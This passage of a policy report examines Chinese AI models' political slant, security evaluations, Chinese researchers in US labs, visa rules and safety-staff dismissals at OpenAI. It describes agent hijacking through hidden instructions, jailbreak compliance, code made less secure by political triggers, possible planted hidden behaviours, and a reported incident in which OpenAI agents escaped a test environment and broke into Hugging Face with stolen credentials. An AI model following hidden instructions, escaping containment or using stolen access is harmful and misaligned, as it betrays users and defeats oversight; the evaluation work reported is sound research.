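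Newer Chinese models vary a lot in how they answer political questions. Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. Some also criticised the government. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered yes and listed major areas of abuse.

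The slant can also change. Ozerov found that it generally weakened when a model's instructions identified its user as a company in the United States, or when the model ran as a coding agent. Some developers have retrained Alibaba's Qwen models to reduce it, though the original positions still sometimes appear.

### How training data produces a slant

American models also give answers more favourable to China when asked in Chinese. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested two American and two Chinese models on 60 political issues. Each model wrote letters, reports and other texts in response to 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. The table gives the share of texts on China-related issues that were positive without any criticism.

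| Model | Developer's country | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | China | 6.3% | 29.5% |

Both American models gave wholly positive answers more often when prompted in Chinese than DeepSeek's model did when prompted in English. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the model's origin. Origin still mattered, especially on subjects such as Tibet and the Uyghurs. The American models also had a slant, as their answers were generally more positive about the United States and more negative about China than those of the Chinese models.

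One likely reason for the language effect is that everyone's models learn partly from Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents, but up to 24 percent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

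They also tested the effect directly by training Llama 2, a model by Meta, further on state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This did not require anyone at Meta to be Chinese or sympathetic to Beijing.

American companies' finished models also contain traces of Chinese state media. Fortune (2026) reported that several versions of Claude and GPT could complete distinctive phrases from it between 3 and nearly 10 percent of the time. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers suspect that this came from ordinary training rather than a deliberate attempt at manipulation, but they worry that governments could exploit it in future.

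Training data also crosses the border in the other direction. The House committees say that Chinese developers used fake accounts to distil American models. If so, a model "made in China" may have learned part of its behaviour from an American one, which would make its origin harder to define.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's general politics depend on who made it. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how popular models describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found that values differed between models from different regions, and also among American models. By contrast, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites studies in which most models have similar politics, including one that placed 96.3 percent of them in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political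 quiz.

Both findings could be right. Models that learn from similar text may converge on tax or abortion but differ on Taiwan, a subject on which Beijing tells Chinese developers what to avoid. Some results also changed substantially when Ozerov forced the models to answer yes or no, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

### Hijacked agents and malicious requests

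CAISI's most alarming results in September 2025 were about security rather than politics. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

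CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them and the American models with 8 percent. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results don't reflect any extra filters on that service.

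Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support only the narrower conclusion that these DeepSeek models were insecure. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to want a model that any criminal can hijack, particularly one with so many users in China.

A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. Researchers in Beijing built it under the same content rules as DeepSeek's models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks tried on it worked. When CAISI used software to create new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as closed American models. It also refused most malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak.

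GLM-5.2's other safeguards were weaker. It never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for known software flaws, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, also attempted this kind of hacking when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it.

The American models had an advantage in the GLM-5.2 tests because CAISI left on their developers' extra safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, and gave the Chinese models none. This was realistic, because someone who downloads a model and runs it privately gets no filters unless they add them. Part of the gap therefore came from the decision to publish the weights, and an American open-weight model would have the same disadvantage.

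CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also sees large differences among Chinese models. In July 2025 it rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Nationality, location and anything else these developers share cannot explain why some of their models are so much safer than others. The differences probably come from how much work each company put into safeguards and from general progress between 2025 and 2026. This is an inference, since none of these tests measured spending. DeepSeek may also have caught up less than Z.ai, since CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4.

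### Insecure code for Tibet

The finding that looks most like sabotage concerns computer code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the client. In one version the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, and in another it was a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each task in 121 variations, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second AI model rated the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated, it was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

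When no client was mentioned, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike picked that example from 120 variations, so it may exaggerate the usual effect. But mentions of Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

R1 refused 45 percent of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong. The model writes out its reasoning, so the researchers could see it plan a full answer, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then decline in one sentence. They ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training. A company might train a model this way to comply with the content rules.

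The insecure code is harder to explain, but CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write it. The company suggests, but did not test, that pro-government training taught the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association affected its work on unrelated tasks. In a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area starts to behave badly elsewhere.

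Other details make sabotage less likely. An attacker trying to break into Tibetan systems would want flaws that appear reliably and that nobody else knows about, but almost three-quarters of the code for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw. Frequent refusals would also draw attention to the model. When the Washington Post reported early results of this research in September 2025, the worst code it described was for the Islamic State, which Beijing has no special reason to single out. That suggests the model generally writes worse code for groups it treats as objectionable.

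CrowdStrike found the same bias, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. So an American model can get the bias from training data, and a company that trains its own model on DeepSeek's output might introduce it without knowing.

None of this rules out sabotage in another Chinese model. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and the experiments with planted loyalties support that warning. That possibility is a reason to examine a model more closely, but there is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has deliberately hidden an attack in one.

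A model can also follow its owner's views without any state involvement, as Elon Musk's Grok does. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares Grok with R1.

### What American models can show about Chinese staff

Many researchers at American labs come from China, including most of those Meta first named for its Superintelligence Lab, so these labs offer a partial test of whether nationality matters. In Ozerov's ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was less pro-China than all ten Chinese models shown.

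That is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, which is that Chinese researchers build Beijing's positions into whatever they work on. DeepSeek is a similar case in reverse, since its models followed Beijing's line even though dozens of its authors had studied or worked in America.

The comparison cannot show that nationality has no effect. Labs do not publish which parts of a model their Chinese researchers worked on. Researchers who emigrate may have different politics from those who stay, and American and Chinese companies differ in their data, customers and legal duties, not just their staff. Isolating the effect of nationality would require comparing teams of different nationalities that train the same model on the same data for the same employer, and nobody seems to have done this.

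Average scores are also almost no help in detecting a single disloyal employee, since a model with a narrow hidden behaviour could still score normally on every question about Tiananmen Square. Comparing models from different countries is therefore useful for judging company policy, but it is a poor way to catch the kind of spies the Pentagon said it feared at Anthropic.

### Beijing's limits on its own AI staff

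China has its own fears about its AI researchers and foreign governments. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports and that those employees could not travel abroad freely. Shortly before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether the state ordered DeepSeek's restrictions or the company chose them, and whether they still apply.

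The clearest case is Manus, an AI agent company. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began investigating almost immediately and later blocked the deal on national security grounds.

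The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale, even though the company had moved to Singapore.

Meta then had to separate the two companies. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). The founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). By September they were running it independently again, but its ownership was unsettled, with the Chinese internet group Tencent possibly its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*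 (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now travel.

This is stronger evidence of the Chinese state's power over people in AI than the wording of its National Intelligence Law, because officials used that power. It supports the concern that Beijing can pressure someone who works for a foreign company, at least when that person is in China. But the officials were trying to keep a company and its technology from passing to an American owner. Nobody has reported that they asked the founders to spy on Meta or tamper with its models.

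The restrictions may also work against China's efforts to bring its researchers home. A Chinese engineer in California who is thinking of joining DeepSeek has to consider that the company or the state might not let them leave again.

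## The China Initiative and the cost of losing foreign researchers

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department tried to counter Chinese espionage by prosecuting researchers on a large scale, under a programme called the China Initiative. Social scientists have since studied the programme's side effects, which nobody has yet done for the 2026 measures against AI companies.

### What the programme prosecuted

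The Justice Department wanted to find and prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. It also aimed to protect critical infrastructure from hostile foreign investors and compromised suppliers, and to counter covert attempts to influence American opinion.

Many of the China Initiative's cases against academics were about incomplete disclosures. Scientists who apply for federal grants have to disclose their other jobs and funding. If they leave out a post at a Chinese university, prosecutors can charge them with fraud or false statements without showing that any secret reached China. According to Thomas of the American Institute of Physics, the Justice Department argued that people who hid such work were deliberately exploiting their employers and funding agencies.

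The department never defined which cases belonged to the programme, so the fullest count comes from journalists at MIT Technology Review, who identified 77 cases in December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft as well as theft for a foreign government. Another 23 concerned researchers' disclosures. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That share was low largely because most of the remaining cases were still open, often with a defendant abroad whom American courts could not reach.

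Several of the cases against academics collapsed. In September 2021 a federal judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Chinese Canadian engineering professor in Tennessee, of hiding a Chinese appointment to get money from NASA. By then seven prosecutions under the programme had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the newspaper that investigators were under pressure to produce indictments.

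The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The FBI arrested him in January 2021 on charges of concealing ties to Chinese institutions. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors concluded they could not prove the charges, and a judge dismissed them all. Chen was an American citizen, so a rule about foreign nationals would not have applied to him. He drew suspicion because of his professional ties to China.

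### Why it ended

Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative in a speech on 23 February 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said that grouping cases under the programme's name had encouraged "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to cases involving China. Scientists had also told the department that its prosecutions over grants were frightening researchers away.

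Olsen insisted that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work, and he did not say they had been biased. But he put new limits on academic cases. His division would supervise them and consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their forms would be less likely to face charges.

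### The defenders' case

Defenders of the programme argue that the threat was real and very large. In January 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) still cites these figures. An open investigation does not prove theft, but it would be surprising if all 2,000 were baseless. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a single Chinese system that includes hacking, theft by insiders and collaborations that disguise technology transfer.

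Some of the programme's cases involved spying. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to get jet-engine secrets by inviting aviation experts to give talks in China. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) found both clear espionage or technology theft and fairly minor administrative offences among the cases.

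Olsen also described Operation Fox Hunt, which Lohn cited as an example of Chinese coercion. According to prosecutors, Chinese agents threatened one target's daughter on social media and flew his elderly father to the United States to warn the target that his family would suffer if he stayed. If the allegations are true, China has put pressure on people in America through their relatives, though the aim in this case was to make the man return to China, not to obtain secrets.

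A low conviction rate might also reflect how hard espionage is to prove. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, made this point after a jury convicted Linwei Ding in January, and urged prosecutors to bring more such cases. The judge's later reversal of Ding's espionage convictions supports that point. But the difficulty of proving espionage does not explain why the cases against Chen and Hu failed, because prosecutors never charged either of them with espionage.

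The best argument for the China Initiative is probably that it deterred theft. A researcher who read about an arrest may have decided not to copy a file, and conviction counts would miss such cases. Nobody has estimated how many thefts the programme prevented, so there is no figure to weigh against its harms.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in the journal PNAS in 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this group said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

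Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the programme's effect. They conducted it for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest. The sample was not random, and frightened people may have been more willing to answer. The programme was also only one source of fear. Among respondents who gave reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 percent named government investigations and 65 percent named anti-Asian violence. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving, and 89 percent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

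To see whether scientists left, Xie and colleagues tracked their employers through 2.3 million papers. By 2018, three to four times as many experienced scientists were returning to China each year as in 2005–2010, and four to five times as many junior scientists. The increase then sped up, and by 2021 the numbers had reached five to six times the 2005–2010 level in most fields, including computer science. The acceleration coincided with the China Initiative, but also with the pandemic and heavy Chinese spending on science. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States had also grown, so more returns did not necessarily mean that each scientist was more likely to leave.

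### Lost output and funding

Two other studies compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined life scientists after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating undisclosed foreign support in 2018. The study included 35,140 scientists who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from elsewhere.

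After 2018 the first group published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison, and their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, scientists blamed lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and their own reluctance to start joint projects.

The drop in citations may overstate how much the science suffered. Scientists tend to cite their collaborators, so someone who stopped working with a team in Shanghai might lose that team's citations without doing worse research. The study also cannot separate the effects of the NIH's investigations from those of the China Initiative, which began in the same year, and it covers biologists and doctors rather than AI researchers.

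*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers science and engineering more broadly. It matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with people from countries other than China. The first group later received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year and was more likely to change topics, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics limited the loss of funding on average, but not for scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields.

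By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. The losses were heaviest in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and computing. The result for computing could be misleading, because a professor who joined an AI company and stopped publishing would count as a loss to science.

Li and colleagues cannot tell whether funding fell because officials turned down more applications or because scientists sent fewer, as many in Xie's survey intended to. The study also attributes any difference that appeared from 2019 onward to tensions with China, although the pandemic probably disrupted work with China more than work with Europe.

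All three studies had consistent findings, and the two that measured output and funding had large comparison groups. The investigations of those years together probably made some American scientists less productive, including many who faced no accusations. It is unknown how much of this was due to the China Initiative alone.

### Chinese AI researchers who stayed

Leading AI researchers from China mostly stayed in the US, despite widespread fears of an exodus. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, worked at US institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

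A hundred people is a small sample, and most were already settled in 2019. The ten who went to China also mattered more than one would expect of ten people. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023, which shows that a single returnee with enough money can build a frontier competitor.

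Researchers had several reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang mention delayed visas, suspicion of espionage, and border officers who confiscated and searched people's devices. China also became more attractive. Ten years ago an ambitious researcher had few chances to do leading AI work there, but several Chinese companies now train frontier models.

Some researchers have changed employers without leaving the United States. In 2025, Yao Shunyu left Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, for its competitor Google. He left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to Metz and Tan. Yao wrote that most people at Anthropic would probably disagree with those statements.

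The larger change is among researchers who never come to the United States. In 2019, 37 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked or studied in China, and 56 percent did so in the United States. By 2025, according to The Economist, nearly 70 percent had stayed in China. The two counts may not be fully comparable, and some staff at American labs no longer appear at conferences because the labs now keep more of their research private. But the shift is too large for these differences to explain all of it. A country can keep almost all of its foreign researchers and still lose its lead in talent if the next generation stays at home.

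### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation that made recruiting from abroad much more expensive by requiring employers to pay $100,000 with a new petition for an H-1B worker. The fee applied to petitions filed after 21 September, and the proclamation did not revoke existing visas, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. That October, the immigration service issued guidance that generally exempted people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as foreign students who had just graduated.

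Judges have disagreed about whether the fee is lawful. In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it under the president's power to restrict entry, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. He held that the fee was an unconstitutional tax. Four days later he paused his ruling so that the government could seek emergency relief, but the appeals court denied it, according to Klasko Immigration Law Partners (2026).

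Trump extended the proclamation for another year on 18 September 2026. On 30 September a third judge, in California, blocked the agencies from collecting the fee under either version until they had gone through public notice and comment. The Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says the fee is not in effect while the litigation continues.

*A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that the government had already started on the slower route of setting a fee by regulation. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a slightly higher fee of $103,265 and took public comments until 24 September. An employer who wants to hire someone from Bangalore next year cannot be sure what it will cost.

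The fee would matter little to a frontier lab that pays its best researchers millions of dollars a year, but it might matter to a university. If a university hired a young researcher from Beijing on an H-1B visa for $70,000 a year, the fee would more than double the first-year cost. Deterring such hires could later hurt the labs, which recruit many of their staff from American universities.

### Senator Cotton's argument for exclusion

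In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from its national laboratories. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, the department's large AI research programme. The Washington Times (2026) reported that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had received approval for access in recent years, not counting permanent residents.

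The senators argued that the department's counterintelligence staff had too many people to screen. They added that screening could not reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, and that Beijing could compel even someone without links to the state to hand over what they had learned. Their concern had a precedent, since China obtained secrets about American nuclear warheads from these laboratories, according to the CIA.

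National laboratories have more reason than most employers to exclude people, because some of the laboratories design nuclear weapons. If the department cannot screen 3,200 people properly, it should admit fewer or hire more screeners. But the senators asked for a ban on access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", which would also cover unclassified research that the laboratories intend to publish. The senators also state as fact in their letter that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", a much stronger claim than that Beijing could pressure some of them.

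The ban would cover green card holders but not naturalised Americans. The best-known suspect in the old nuclear cases, Wen Ho Lee, was an American citizen born in Taiwan. Prosecutors dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

### How much a lab would slow down

Nobody has measured how much a frontier lab would slow if it excluded its foreign nationals. Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the benefits of Chinese talent far outweigh the risk of espionage, and Helen Toner of CSET called a crackdown a "real threat" to American companies' edge. Both know the field well, but they were giving opinions rather than estimates. The order of June 2026 came closest to a test, but Anthropic did not publish how much work it lost.

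Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30 percent of a lab's researchers are foreign nationals and the lab excludes them all. If progress depends only on the number of researchers, the lab slows by 30 percent, and a year's work takes about 17 months.

But AI research also needs computing power, and each remaining researcher would have more of it. Suppose progress is proportional to researchers^0.4 × computing^0.6, so that doubling both doubles progress. With 70 percent of the researchers and the same chips, the lab would work at 0.7^0.4, or about 87 percent, of its old speed. A year's work would then take just under 14 months.

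The real loss would probably be greater at first, because some of the people who left would be the only ones who understood a particular part of the system. The lab could later train replacements, which would be fairly easy if only one lab excluded foreigners, but much harder if every American lab did so at once and competed for the same citizens.

If Anthropic alone dismissed its foreign researchers, most could join Google or OpenAI, and the United States would lose little. But if the government barred them from every lab, many would leave the country.

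### Whether rivals would gain

Some of those researchers would probably go to allied countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Britain and Germany are growing closer to the United States in AI research but not to China, so a researcher who moved from San Francisco to London would still work largely within America's network. Others would take their know-how to China. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, confidentiality agreements can protect specific information but not general expertise.

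A famous precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Officials revoked his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected he was a communist. After five years under restrictions, he went to China, where he led the development of its missiles. We can't predict what a thousand AI engineers would do from one exceptional man in a young field, but his case shows how badly excluding a foreign researcher can backfire.

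Chinese labs may gain less from additional researchers now than China did in 1955, because they already have many good ones, and most of DeepSeek's were trained in China. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes the company as staffed entirely by domestic researchers, many with no academic time abroad. Chinese labs' greatest shortage is of advanced chips, where Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has a major advantage. Another hundred engineers would add less at a lab where people already wait for computing time, unless the new engineers knew how to get more out of the same chips, which was Ding's speciality at Google.

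### AI systems as substitutes for researchers

AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs and do a growing share of their research, so an engineer who mainly writes software should be easier to replace. In the example above, a lab could make up for some of the lost 30 percent by running more AI agents, if it had enough chips for both the agents and the experiments.

Automation may instead make labs more dependent on the people who decide what the agents should work on. A poor choice of experiment wastes four people's time when a researcher directs three junior colleagues, but it wastes far more work when the same researcher directs hundreds of agents. A lab might therefore need fewer people but care more about getting the best ones, and many of the best come from abroad. If AI systems also learn to choose experiments better than people do, this reason for depending on scarce researchers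 will weaken as well.

Nationality rules can also cut people off from AI systems, as the June order did at Anthropic. The more work those systems do, the more a lab loses under such a rule, even if nobody leaves.

Automating research also helps rivals. If a Chinese lab can run good automated researchers of its own, it has less need to recruit people from California, and the advantage shifts to whoever has the most computing power.

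### Delay as a benefit

Some people want AI development to slow down so that safety research and regulation can catch up. They might count an extra two to five months a year as a benefit of excluding foreign researchers.

The usual reply is that rivals may not slow down. In the made-up example, American labs would lose between 1.6 and 3.6 months of progress each year. If Chinese labs started six months behind and kept their old pace, they would catch up in between 20 months and just under four years. After that, American staffing rules would do little to delay the most capable models.

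This reply is weaker if Chinese labs depend on copying American ones, because they would then slow down when American labs did. The White House's accusations of large-scale distillation suggest that they copy a good deal, but DeepSeek and Moonshot also do original research.

Excluding foreigners is a poor way to slow AI development to improve safety. It would remove safety researchers along with other foreign staff, and it would not make a lab stop when a model looked dangerous. A lab with a six-month lead can use some of that time for extra tests before a release, but if it loses its lead by dismissing staff, it will be under more pressure to skip them.

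## Visas, dismissals and who speaks up about safety

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

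The published accounts do not include the researchers' nationality or immigration status. Their case matters because it may change what former colleagues think they would lose by raising a safety problem, and those on work visas can lose more than US citizens.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI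 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that senior people at OpenAI knew about the work.

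Wang's case was about an executive's email account. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she received access to the account for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove her access, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

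OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, because OpenAI might have had a clear general ban on sharing confidential documents but not have decided how it applied to an auditor it had invited in. The company could let outsiders judge this part of the dispute by publishing the rule, without releasing the confidential documents.

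OpenAI does need some rule of this kind. An auditor that receives details of an unreleased model can leak them, and a lab could protect little if each researcher decided alone what to share.

The researchers say that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the dismissals could cause such fear even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because employees who don't know what the offence was may avoid anything that resembles it, including a frank call with an auditor.

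### What a work visa adds to the cost

An American who loses a job at a frontier lab loses a salary and perhaps some shares. The shares alone can be a strong reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

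A worker on an H-1B visa who is dismissed can also lose the right to live in the United States, because the visa depends on a job with a particular employer. The employer has to notify the immigration service when the job ends. From the end of the job, the worker has up to 60 days, or less if the visa period runs out sooner, to leave, switch to another status or find an employer who will file a new petition. A spouse and children whose visas depend on the worker's face the same deadline.

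Applying for permanent residence can make the worker even more dependent on the employer, who usually starts the process by filing a petition. If the worker loses the job before the government approves the petition, the next employer generally has to start again. Once the petition has been approved for 180 days, the old employer can no longer cancel it by withdrawing it, and the worker keeps their place in the queue. In the final stage, a worker whose own residence application has been pending for 180 days can move to a similar job without starting again.

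People born in India or China can spend many years between these stages, because the law limits how many employment-based green cards go to each country. The queue normally depends on birthplace, so a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai usually waits in the Chinese queue and may depend on an employer for far longer than a colleague born in Toronto. Someone who already has a green card has none of these worries, whatever their nationality.

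The pressure is probably weaker at AI labs than at most companies that sponsor visas. Rival labs compete for good researchers and can file a petition within days, and the most accomplished researchers can apply for permanent residence without an employer. But rivals may hesitate to hire a researcher whom a lab has publicly accused of mishandling secrets, and 60 days gives that researcher little time to clear their name.

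Fear of losing a visa might also discourage leaks, since a leaker risks dismissal too. But it would do little to stop a thief who plans to leave the country anyway. Linwei Ding, for example, had already booked his flight to Beijing when Google discovered his uploads. A researcher who wants to report a dangerous model and still live in California has more reason to fear losing a visa.

### Studies of workers on visas

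Economists have studied whether visas tie workers to their employers, with mixed results. In *Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, Depew, Norlander and Sørensen (2017) used employee records from six large Indian technology firms operating in the United States. They found that workers on temporary visas changed employers fairly often but tended to leave the country when unemployment was high. So the visas did not tie them to one company, at least while other companies were hiring.

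Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow (2012), in *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card*, estimated that getting a green card through an employer raised a worker's pay by about $11,860 a year. That suggests temporary status weakens a worker's bargaining position, perhaps by making it harder to threaten to leave.

The evidence about complaints comes from workplaces very different from AI companies. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared fingerprints with immigration authorities. After it began in a county, safety regulators received fewer complaints from workplaces with Hispanic workers, and injuries at those workplaces increased. Many of these workers had reason to fear that they or their relatives would be deported, which is a much greater threat than having 60 days to find a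 new job. The study still supports the worry that fear about immigration can stop people from reporting dangers, which then get worse.

None of these studies covers AI labs. Visa holders there probably report fewer safety problems than citizens do, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Whistleblower protection in California

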